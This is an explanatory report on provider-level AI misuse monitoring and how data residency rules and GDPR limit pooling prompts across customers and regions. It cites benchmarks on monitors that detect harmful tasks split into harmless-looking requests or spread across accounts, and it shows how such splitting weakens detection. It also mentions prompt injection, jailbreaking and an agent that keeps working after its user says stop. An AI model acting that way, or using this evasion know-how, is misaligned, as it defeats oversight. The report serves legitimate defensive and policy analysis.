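# Data residency law and the feasibility of centralized AI misuse monitoring

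## How AI companies watch for misuse, and what data residency means

Companies that develop or host large AI models and sell access to them check the text and images that customers send (prompts, or inputs) and what the models return (outputs). This is called provider-level monitoring. Providers look for fraud, preparations for cyberattacks or biological weapons, images of child sexual abuse, and signs that someone is using stolen credentials.

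Business prompts also contain patient records, draft contracts and unpublished accounts. Many countries regulate who may see such material and where a company may hold it. Customers therefore ask for data residency, a commitment, usually in a contract, to store or process their data in a region they choose. This conflicts with misuse monitoring whenever finding misuse would mean copying or reading records in a place that the customer or the law has ruled out.

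### The path of a prompt

Suppose an insurer in Frankfurt uses a model to summarise the medical reports attached to claims. It rents the model from a cloud host, such as Microsoft, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose data centres run models that other companies developed. The developer may never see the traffic. Microsoft tells customers of Foundry, its service for renting models, that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, even when OpenAI developed the model. Microsoft then has to do the monitoring.

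A claims handler may type a single line, but the insurer's software can attach the medical report and earlier correspondence before sending the request. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of AI agents in regulated finance, describes a system in which customer data passed through a document store used for retrieval and the endpoint where the model receives requests, neither of which the older software had needed. Regulated data could leave the permitted environment at either point. To prevent this, a proxy inside the permitted boundary removed personal data before the request went on to the model.

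The request travels encrypted, and a computer at the receiving end has to decrypt it before any check can run. This decryption happens in a particular place, and a company other than the AI provider may do it. OpenAI uses a contractor, Cloudflare, to decrypt requests to its own US and European addresses inside the chosen region.

Before a prompt reaches the model, classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, check it for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and assign a severity. The service blocks anything above a set threshold. Classifiers also check the model's answer before it goes back to the insurer. Microsoft does not store prompts or outputs for this filtering, and the model does not retain them.

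Both checks run during the exchange. Later or slower inspection requires a stored log, and companies differ considerably in what they log. For customers who buy directly from it, OpenAI by default generates misuse logs for all API use, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Google Cloud logs only suspicious prompts for most of its own models, but it logs every prompt and response for a class of models it calls "Advanced AI", which includes Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra.

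A history of a customer's traffic lets the host examine the customer's conduct over time. Microsoft scores customers on how often harmful content appears in their traffic, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards (jailbreaking) raise the score. A language model may then re-examine a sample of the flagged material to confirm the finding.

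Flagged prompts or outputs may then go to human review, meaning that someone at the developer, the cloud host or the customer reads them. Microsoft uses its own staff when automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Its reviewers work from locked-down computers, need a manager's approval, and retrieve individual records by request number. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

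Customers who cannot allow outsiders to read their files can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft then neither stores their prompts for review nor lets staff read them, though automated checks continue. Microsoft warns that detection without human review "may be less accurate" but does not say by how much.

The remaining inspection point, an inspection service, lies off the main path. It receives prompts or outputs to check them for misuse, and a company other than the model's host can run it. Developers can build one such service, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, into their own applications. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), it flags possible problems when a developer's software calls it, and leaves the developer to decide what to do about them. If the Frankfurt insurer rented its model from one company and its inspection from another, both companies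 would receive the medical report.

### Location, processing, readers and retention

Four questions apply to every copy made along this path: where it is stored, where it is processed, who can read it, and how long the company keeps it. Customers and vendors often treat these as a single question of "residency", but the answers can differ widely for a single prompt.

Storage and processing are the easiest pair to confuse. Anthropic's *Data residency* page describes an independent setting for each. The processing setting controls where the model runs, and customers can choose either the United States or anywhere in the world. The storage setting currently offers only the United States. A European company that buys directly from Anthropic therefore cannot use these settings to keep either storage or processing in Europe.

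OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* uses "data residency" for storage and "inference residency" for running the model. OpenAI offers ten regions to businesses that build on its models, but regional processing is available only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, which include India, Japan and the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores content locally but may process and temporarily hold it elsewhere. The residency commitment does not cover account details, billing records or usage statistics in any region.

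*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, uses the stricter term "jurisdiction-bounded inference", which it defines as processing confined to named jurisdictions, with controls at the network's edge and audit logs kept in the same jurisdiction. A region that offers only storage would not meet this definition.

A record's location does not determine who can read it. For example, several hosts offer Claude Fable 5 on different terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers the company's model-rental service, states that AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review what classifiers flag, and that Anthropic receives none of it. Google Cloud requires customers of the same model to enable sharing of the logged data with Anthropic, although Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data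 stays in Google's cloud. A customer who asked only where the data is stored would therefore get much the same answer from both hosts.

How long a company retains prompts and outputs is also separate from whether people read them. AWS's *Data retention* page explains how an organisation can let AWS store its prompts for automated checks but forbid human review. An organisation that does this loses access to Fable unless it has an approved exemption, because Anthropic requires human review. More intensive monitoring does not always mean longer storage. Google Cloud keeps suspicious prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days, but keeps the complete logs for "Advanced AI" for no more than 30.

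Under zero data retention (ZDR), the strictest setting, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company still keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because the law requires it to report such material.

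### A prompt stored in Frankfurt

AWS divides its cloud into Regions, and Frankfurt is one of them. To cope with heavy demand, the insurer can let AWS send its requests to other Regions. Under the European version of this arrangement, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* page, stored data remain in Frankfurt by default, but the prompt and the answer may travel to another Region within the EU for processing. AWS says that, as a general rule, processing there happens only in memory and nothing is stored.

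Misuse monitoring creates an exception to that rule. When a model requires a log for abuse detection, AWS stores the log in the Region that processed the request. So if the insurer uses Fable 5 with this routing switched on, its claims files can stay in Frankfurt while a copy of one medical report is stored in another EU country for up to 30 days. The insurer could truthfully tell a regulator that its database is in Germany, but that would omit the copy a person is most likely to read.

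A global version of the routing costs about 10% less and removes the European limit. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* shows that requests to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, can go from Frankfurt to any of AWS's commercial Regions, including São Paulo and Sydney. AWS records the processing Region in a log kept in the starting Region, so the customer can find out afterwards where a request was processed. But *HACO* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more reliable, compares the major platforms and finds one whose global endpoint does not show users where processing took place.

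Microsoft's engineers sometimes need to open records in an EU data centre from outside the EU, usually to repair a fault that automated tools cannot fix. Microsoft acknowledges that European privacy law considers this a transfer of data, even though the records remain on its European machines. For misuse review, however, when a customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the employees authorised to read flagged prompts are also located there.

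### Residency, localization and the law

Data residency is an option that customers buy, while data localization is required by law. OpenAI adds 10% to the price of its newer models for data residency, and Anthropic charges the same premium to keep processing in the United States. The OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Data Localisation Measures* (2022) defines data localization as an explicit requirement to store or process data within a country's territory, but notes that no official definition exists. The OECD notes elsewhere that some writers also count legal limits on sending data abroad, since these too lead companies to keep more data in the country. The broader definition is more useful for discussing monitoring, because either kind of rule can stop a provider from bringing records to one place.

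ECIPE's *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, from a trade policy think tank, cites an explicit rule in Russia, a 2014 law that requires companies to record, store and update citizens' personal data in databases inside the country. The strictest laws also ban transferring data abroad, so storage, processing and access must all happen domestically. A residency setting that covers only storage might satisfy a duty to keep data in a local database, but it would not satisfy a ban on transfer if the provider still ran the model abroad.

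Two other bodies of law apply whether or not a country has localization rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data and restricts sending that data outside the European Economic Area. Secrecy rules bind particular professions and industries, and can forbid disclosure to any outsider, even one in the same city. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the company's customers work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and want any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

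Monitoring fits most easily within these limits when a filter checks one prompt inside one region and stores nothing. But some serious misuse shows up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic differed on whether customers must accept stored logs to detect it.

An attacker with stolen credentials at the Frankfurt insurer and at a shipping firm in Singapore could send half of a hacking project through each. Microsoft separates the prompts it stores for human review by geography, and by customer within each geography, so a reviewer who opened the insurer's records would see only half the project, which might look innocent. For its general security work, however, Microsoft brings together system logs from around the world, mainly in the United States, with direct identifiers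 replaced. It argues that its protections would be significantly less effective without these logs, which consist largely of sign-ins and system events and are much less revealing than a medical report. The central question is whether a provider can detect misuse across customers and borders if it is not allowed to combine their records.

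## What it takes to detect misuse spread over many requests

How much a provider loses when it cannot combine records depends on where the signs of misuse appear. They may all be in a single request, or they may emerge only over a conversation, over weeks of use by one account, or across accounts that seem unrelated. Wider comparisons require keeping more data, usually for longer.

| What the monitor examines | What someone must keep | For how long | What goes unnoticed otherwise |
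| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One request and its answer | Nothing once the check ends | Seconds | Openly harmful requests |
| One session | The conversation so far, including files and tool results | Until the session ends | Tasks whose purpose emerges step by step |
| One account over time | An account identifier, suspicion scores and the most suspicious prompts | Weeks or months | Slow projects and repeated attempts |
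| Many linked accounts | The same for every account, plus details that connect them, such as payment records | At least as long as the campaign | Campaigns that look innocent in each account |

### One request

Checking a single request requires no record of earlier ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately. This is often enough to catch a plainly harmful request.

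Such checks are weaker against repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) compiled AI developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or web page gives a model instructions the user never intended. Attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. A filter without stored history has no record of the first nine attempts when it checks the tenth.

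### One session

A session is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent that works through a task using tools such as email and web search. Some problems are visible only when several steps of a session are viewed together. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much the conversation history helps in detecting misuse. The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In 582 of them, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests, usually about seven, that each look harmless on their own. Another 583 are harmless counterparts. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated its tools. In the main tests it was also the monitor, scoring messages for suspicion from 1 to 10.

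The monitor caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts when it was given only the agent's current message, and 95.6% when it was given the whole conversation so far. In both cases the researchers capped false alarms at 10% of the harmless transcripts. The AUC also rose, from 0.904 to 0.960. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

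Nearly all of this gain came from reading the conversation history. The monitors also differed in what they rated, since the single-message monitor rated the agent's latest action and the whole-conversation monitor rated the combined intent of the tasks. But a version that read the whole conversation and rated only the latest action still caught 94.3%.

More history did not help in every test. In a separate set of transcripts, the harmful instruction came from outside, for instance in an email the agent opened. The monitor that rated combined intent read everything but did little better than guessing on these transcripts, with an AUC of 0.521. The version that rated the latest action reached 0.985, and the single-message monitor reached 0.921. A provider that stores whole conversations but looks for the wrong thing in them can therefore do worse than one that stores nothing.

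The monitors also tended to raise the alarm early. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful transcript between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The monitor that rated combined intent placed its first alarm inside that stretch in only 16.6% of cases, and most of its other first alarms came too soon. An early alarm may prevent harm, but it also interrupts people before anything harmful has happened. When the agent refused the harmful request at the outset, monitors that rated actions still raised an alarm in 28–48% of transcripts with most of the models tested.

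These results are based on machine-written conversations and a generous false-alarm allowance of 10%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would stop or review 100,000 of them. History probably does help detection, but a provider would have to set a much stricter threshold and would catch less misuse.

A provider can often get this benefit without storing anything. Many applications resend the earlier conversation with each new request, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The monitor can then read the whole session while it processes the latest request, inside the customer's chosen region. Data residency and ZDR therefore do little to hinder monitoring within a single session.

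### One account over time

To detect misuse that a user spreads over many separate conversations, the provider has to keep some information from one conversation to the next and know that the conversations belong to the same user.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how little of each user's history a monitor could keep. It simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests, and an automated filter scored each request for harm. A second model then read up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together and decided whether the user was harmful. Judging prompts together rather than one at a time raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the second model was Llama-3-70B. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B, which suggests that a model must reason well about a user's history to benefit much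 from it.

The researchers tried keeping each user's most recent requests instead, but this worked less well because ordinary requests pushed older suspicious ones out of the record. Even the better design produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

Thirty prompts take up little storage, but they can come from any point in the account's history. A rule limiting how many prompts a provider could keep would therefore have little effect on this design. A short deletion deadline would do more damage because it would erase the early evidence.

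The experiment measured history in requests, so it does not show how many days of history a provider needs, but real cases give a rough idea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole AI credentials from one of their victims. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, which would cover all of that activity, while a seven-day log would hold only the last third.

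The stolen key also shows why an account's history is sensitive. The account belonged to a legitimate organisation, so its records could contain that organisation's work alongside the attackers' requests. If someone stole the Frankfurt insurer's credentials, an investigator reviewing its account history might have to read through genuine medical reports to find the intrusion.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the provider can trace each request to the user who sent it. This is reasonable for personal subscriptions, but a business's software may send the requests of thousands of employees through a single account. The provider then sees what looks like one very active user, and only the business can tell which employee sent each request.

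### Many linked accounts

The account is also the wrong unit to monitor when one group controls many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an extreme case. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It accuses them of breaching its terms through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

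That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a business user. In a typical prompt, the user asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. This became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, technical details attached to requests, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Much of this evidence is account and billing records, which residency commitments such as OpenAI's do not cover. A provider may therefore be able to link accounts centrally even when prompts must stay in their regions. But the fraudulent networks also bought access through cloud hosts, and a host may hold the billing records for its own customers. In some cases Anthropic relied on other companies that had seen the same actors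 on their platforms.

Providers can also link accounts by what people ask for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its models without staff reading individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private details can still leak from such a system, describes the system's safeguards. A model first summarises each chat, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar chats and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Finally, another model checks each group's summary for anything that could identify a person.

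*Clio* found several networks of accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, accounts used the same elaborate prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. The system also flagged accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. Because it compares meaning, it can find coordination that a search for matching words would miss.

Grouping only produced leads, however, and Anthropic's staff had to investigate the accounts before concluding that they had broken the rules. The privacy protections of the first stage therefore did not cover the whole process. Discarding small groups protects individuals but can hide a small campaign. Anthropic also excluded trusted organisations with ZDR agreements from the analysis, so its successes are not evidence about misuse among those customers.

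A system that periodically regroups all past conversations is too slow to stop an attack in progress. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to work on live traffic. It scores each request for suspicion, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest existing group, which can contain requests from any account. When enough suspicious material accumulates in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

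The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.35–3.09% of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.72%.

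Both monitors did worse when there were 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one. At the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%. The cross-account monitor's advantage was clearer at more sensitive settings. To catch 85% of attacks, it wrongly refused 4.3% of ordinary conversations, compared with about 9% for the standard monitor.

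This is the most direct measurement of what account linking adds, and the gain is useful but moderate. The researchers report that the gain shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and a large provider's ordinary traffic probably outnumbers attacks by far more than 100 to one. Even with a 1.47% false-alarm rate, a monitor would wrongly refuse nearly 15,000 conversations in every million. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a newer model might extract more from the same records.

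The system stores a numerical summary of each group and a selection of earlier conversations, ranked by how suspicious they are. Storing examples for longer did not always improve detection. During two months of testing by people who tried to defeat an early version, ambiguous examples stayed in the store too long and caused false alarms. In response, the team removed duplicates and showed the final model only the strongest evidence. In the tests, the monitor also flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but extra length within a single conversation stopped helping fairly early.

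Company investigations suggest that linking matters in practice, although they do not always start from logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners, public information and the company's own detection tools among its sources of leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, then to a much larger operation built around a supposed expert institute in Israel. In the stolen-credentials case, Anthropic at first saw several apparently unrelated criminal groups, each with its own tools. Investigators compared their methods and aims and concluded that the groups belonged to the same extortion operation, ShinyHunters.

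Linking also requires a provider to keep some identifying details after it closes an account, so that it can recognise a banned group that returns. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the accounts of a fraud operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations.

Even complete records would show only part of some campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees wrote much of its published material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they were working for.

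These reports show that companies have found networks by comparing accounts. They do not give a detection rate, because companies cannot count the campaigns they miss. Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical. Many of OpenAI's cases involve ChatGPT accounts, not regulated businesses with zero-data-retention agreements, so they are weak evidence of how much misuse a provider would find in a bank's or hospital's traffic.

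### An invented example: one store or four

None of these cases shows what happens when a provider has the same records but must keep them apart. The following example uses invented numbers to isolate that effect.

Suppose that over 30 days a malicious group produces 12 flagged requests on average, and an innocent group produces 3. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. The provider investigates any group that reaches 8 flagged requests. If all the records are in one store, the provider catches the malicious group about 91% of the time and wrongly flags the innocent one about 1.2% of the time.

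Now suppose that both groups spread their requests evenly over four regional stores that cannot combine their records. Each store receives an average of 3 flagged requests from the malicious group, the same average that the single store received from the innocent group. The chance that a given store receives 8 or more is therefore 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − (1 − 0.012)⁴, or about 5%.

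The provider could lower the alarm threshold in each store to 3 flagged requests. Each store then catches the malicious group 58% of the time, and at least one of the four catches it about 97% of the time. But the innocent group, with an average of 0.75 flagged requests per store, now sets off an alarm in at least one store about 15% of the time.

| Arrangement | Alarm | Malicious group caught | Innocent group wrongly flagged |
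| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled store | 8 | 91% | 1.2% |
| Four separate stores | 8 | 5% | Under 0.001% |
| Four separate stores | 3 | 97% | 15% |
| Four separate stores | 4 | 82% | 2.9% |
| One pooled store | 7 | 95% | 3.4% |

The fall from 91% to 5% exaggerates how much separation reduces detection, because a sensible provider would adjust the alarm. With the alarm set at 4, separate stores catch 82% of malicious groups and wrongly flag 2.9% of innocent ones. A pooled store with the alarm set at 7 catches 95% at a similar false-alarm rate. On these numbers, separation lowers detection by about 13 percentage points after a reasonable adjustment.

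A provider that keeps its records in separate stores can keep detection high by lowering the alarm threshold, but this produces more false alarms. Among 10,000 innocent groups, the pooled store with a threshold of 8 would flag about 120, while the four stores with a threshold of 3 would flag about 1,500. If staff review every alarm, keeping the records apart means they read the prompts of many more innocent customers.

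The example assumes that every flagged request counts equally, that an alarm in any one store is enough to catch the group, and that each store can link requests from the same group. The last assumption is optimistic because linking accounts takes so much work. Real campaigns also come in bursts, so the counts would vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

The result depends most on the assumption that the malicious group's requests are split evenly among the four stores. If three-quarters of them go to one store and the rest are divided among the other three, detection with the original alarm is about 68%. If all of them go to one store, as would happen if the group attacked a single company whose traffic stays in one region, detection returns to 91%, the same as without separation. Separation also does little harm when one severe request justifies action, since whichever store receives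 it can raise the alarm alone.

Where the split does matter in this example, the stores could repair the damage by sharing only their counts, without exchanging prompts. The total would again average 12 for the malicious group and 3 for the innocent one, so the provider would recover the pooled result exactly. The provider would still need a way to recognise the same group in different regions, and the individual requests would need to look suspicious enough to be counted. Anthropic's distillation case might not have met the second condition, because a regional filter has little reason to flag a prompt that asks for help with data analysis.

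## When the GDPR allows prompts to be inspected for misuse

The GDPR has no specific rule on inspecting prompts for misuse, so a provider has to meet the regulation's general requirements. These depend on whether the prompts contain personal data, which company is responsible for the inspection and what legal basis that company can claim. The company needs further justification to process health data or data about suspected crimes, or to ban users automatically.

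### Coded prompts and the SRB ruling

Article 4(1) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. The medical reports that the Frankfurt insurer sends clearly qualify. A prompt containing only code may not, but the provider usually has to open it to find out, and the account details sent with it may identify an employee. Article 4(2) defines processing broadly enough to include an automated check lasting a fraction of a second. The GDPR therefore applies even to a zero-retention service, though its provider has less to justify than one that keeps logs.

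A company could pseudonymise prompts before sending them to an inspection service, by replacing names with codes and keeping the key that links the two. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on whether pseudonymised data are still personal data for a recipient without the key.

The case, EDPS v SRB, followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-character code. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

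A summary in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. By the same logic, the Frankfurt insurer would have to tell claimants about an inspection service even if the service could not identify them.

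Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, identifies two conditions in the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify people in other ways, such as by checking the data against other sources. Prompts will often fail the second condition. Removing a claimant's name from a medical report does little if the report still describes a rare disease and an accident in a named village.

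Deloitte could not tell whether one participant or several had made a comment, but a service monitoring for misuse across requests has to know which ones came from the same user. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, treats people as identifiable in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A code that stays the same from one request to the next would probably make a user identifiable under that definition, since the service uses the code to raise an alarm about that user. A safety signal showing only that a large company had two severe alerts last week is much more likely to be anonymous.

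The draft also rules out the SRB argument for many inspection services. If a service works on a customer's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the customer's point of view. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Privacy, calls this "striking" because the SRB case itself concerned data sent to a company in that position. The Court had declined to examine the point. The UK regulator agrees with the EDPB, but no EU court has confirmed this view.

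EU lawmakers may change some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including a narrower definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition from its draft (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

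The Council would instead add rules on pseudonymisation. Its June compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) contains a new Article 29a, including a paragraph on what happens when a company passes on pseudonymised data. That could matter to an inspection service that forwards pseudonymised alerts. According to another Council of the EU note, the article would also move existing guidance on identifiability into the binding text and require an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation.

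None of these GDPR amendments is in force. When White wrote on 22 October, the European Parliament had not settled its position, which it must do before talks between the institutions can start. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy.

### Customer instructions and the provider's own aims

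An insurer that decides to use a model to summarise claims is the controller for that work. The model's host is a processor because it handles the claims on the insurer's behalf. Misuse checks can fit within the same arrangement. For example, the insurer might instruct the host to block harmful requests and report any sign that someone has stolen the insurer's credentials.

Article 28 requires a contract between the insurer and the host. The host may process the data only on the insurer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The host must keep the data confidential and secure, obtain approval for subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the host sends prompts to an outside inspection service, that service is a subcontractor and the insurer may object to it.

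The provider's role changes when it inspects prompts for its own purposes. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on these roles reserve some decisions for the controller, including which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. Anthropic sets a 30-day retention period and requires human review for its most capable models, which suggests it is a controller for that monitoring.

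A provider can reply that the customer accepted these terms when it chose the service. The EDPB allows a processor to offer a standard service on its own terms, as long as the customer makes the final decision to approve them. This argument is fairly strong for checks that protect the customer, such as a search for stolen credentials. It is weaker when the provider compares the insurer's prompts with those of a shipping firm to find people planning attacks on others. Neither customer needs that comparison to run its own business, and neither can see or control the other's data.

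Whether the provider is a processor or a controller depends on who actually makes the decisions about processing, even if the contract calls it a processor. The provider can be a processor when it generates the summary and a controller when it investigates the same prompt for misuse. As a controller, it needs its own legal basis and, under Article 14, must usually inform people whose data it received from someone else. The insurer also needs a legal basis for sharing the data for misuse investigations. If the insurer and provider decide on the monitoring together, Article 26 makes them joint controllers, and they must agree who handles which duties.

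### Finding a legal basis

Article 6(1) lists six legal bases, most of which fit misuse monitoring badly. A patient whose medical report appears in a prompt has not consented to the AI company inspecting it, and a criminal could withdraw consent. The contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data the company uses, and the patient has no contract with the company. The vital interests basis might cover an emergency, such as a credible threat to someone's life, but not routine checks. Private companies can rarely use the public task basis.

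A legal obligation would be a firmer basis, but Article 6(3) requires it to come from EU or member state law, so a US duty to report child sexual abuse material doesn't qualify. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* notes that a company may have a legitimate interest in answering a foreign authority's request if refusal would bring penalties, but the company must still weigh that interest against people's rights.

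The EU's AI Act gives providers only limited help in justifying the inspection of prompts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives little attention to malicious misuse. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against misuse, but the code is voluntary. The Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and a provider could argue that this includes monitoring. But this duty does not explicitly require reading or storing prompts, so it is uncertain whether it would justify logging all traffic.

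That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The GDPR's recitals, which explain the binding articles, provide some support. Recital 47 recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and Recital 49 does the same for processing that is strictly necessary to protect networks and information systems. Recital 49 fits attacks on the provider's own service, including the use of stolen credentials. It less clearly covers a user who asks for help attacking somebody else's network, and it does not cover biological weapons. In these cases the provider has to rely on the general test in Article 6(1)(f), which allows it to consider the interests of third parties.

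### Applying the legitimate-interests test

The provider has to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Opinion 28/2024 of the EDPB (2024), on personal data in AI models, explains these steps and gives fraud and threat detection as examples of possible legitimate interests. It leaves the result to be decided case by case, so the conclusions below about particular kinds of monitoring are arguments rather than established law.

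The first step should cause few problems if the provider is specific about its interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interests, issued for consultation, apply the same test in other settings. According to a summary in the National Law Review, companies that process data to prevent fraud should name the type of fraud and the data they need to prevent it. A provider that cites only "safety" would struggle to meet this standard, and would do much better to cite "detecting the use of stolen credentials to attack other organisations".

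**Single-request screening** has the strongest case. A provider cannot recognise a harmful request without examining it, and an automated check that stores nothing is about the least intrusive way to do so. Its scale still counts against it, as A&O Shearman reports the EDPB's warning that some security tools analyse communications extensively and intrusively, which can significantly affect the balance. But the EDPB also allows regulators to consider whether a provider has tried to prevent misuse of its model, such as phishing or deepfakes. Screening that deletes its results immediately is likely to pass.

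A 30-day log needs more justification because staff may read it and a thief or a court order could expose it. Anthropic's stolen-credentials case, in which criminals used one key for about three weeks, supports keeping some records for that long, but it does not show that a provider needs every prompt. Google Cloud keeps only suspicious prompts for most of its own models, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues improved detection with no more than 30 prompts per user. A regulator could reasonably ask why a complete log is necessary.

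The provider's best argument for keeping complete logs is that some prompts look suspicious only after other evidence appears, and a selective log would already have deleted them. This argument is stronger for models that could help with serious cyberattacks than for a model that drafts marketing emails, so a provider has good reason to justify complete logs separately for each model. Logging all traffic because such a system is simpler to build would be hard to defend.

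**Cross-customer comparison** is the hardest to justify. The EDPB's opinion requires a company to consider less intrusive alternatives that would achieve its purpose "just as effectively". In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, comparing accounts caught moderately more attacks than judging each conversation separately, so the less intrusive method did not meet that standard. But a provider may be able to catch many of the additional attacks by sharing counts of suspicious requests between regions. If so, it would have trouble showing that it needs to pool the prompts themselves.

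It is unresolved how much more effective a central system must be than local ones to justify centralization. The 2008 case Huber concerned Germany's central register of foreign nationals. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court, argued that local registers were preferable if they worked adequately, even if a central one worked better. The EDPB quotes that advice in a footnote to its opinion. The Court was more favourable to centralization and accepted that a central register could be necessary if it helped authorities apply residence law more effectively. The advice and the judgment both concerned a public register with a basis in law, so they are only a guide to how a court would treat a private company's prompt logs.

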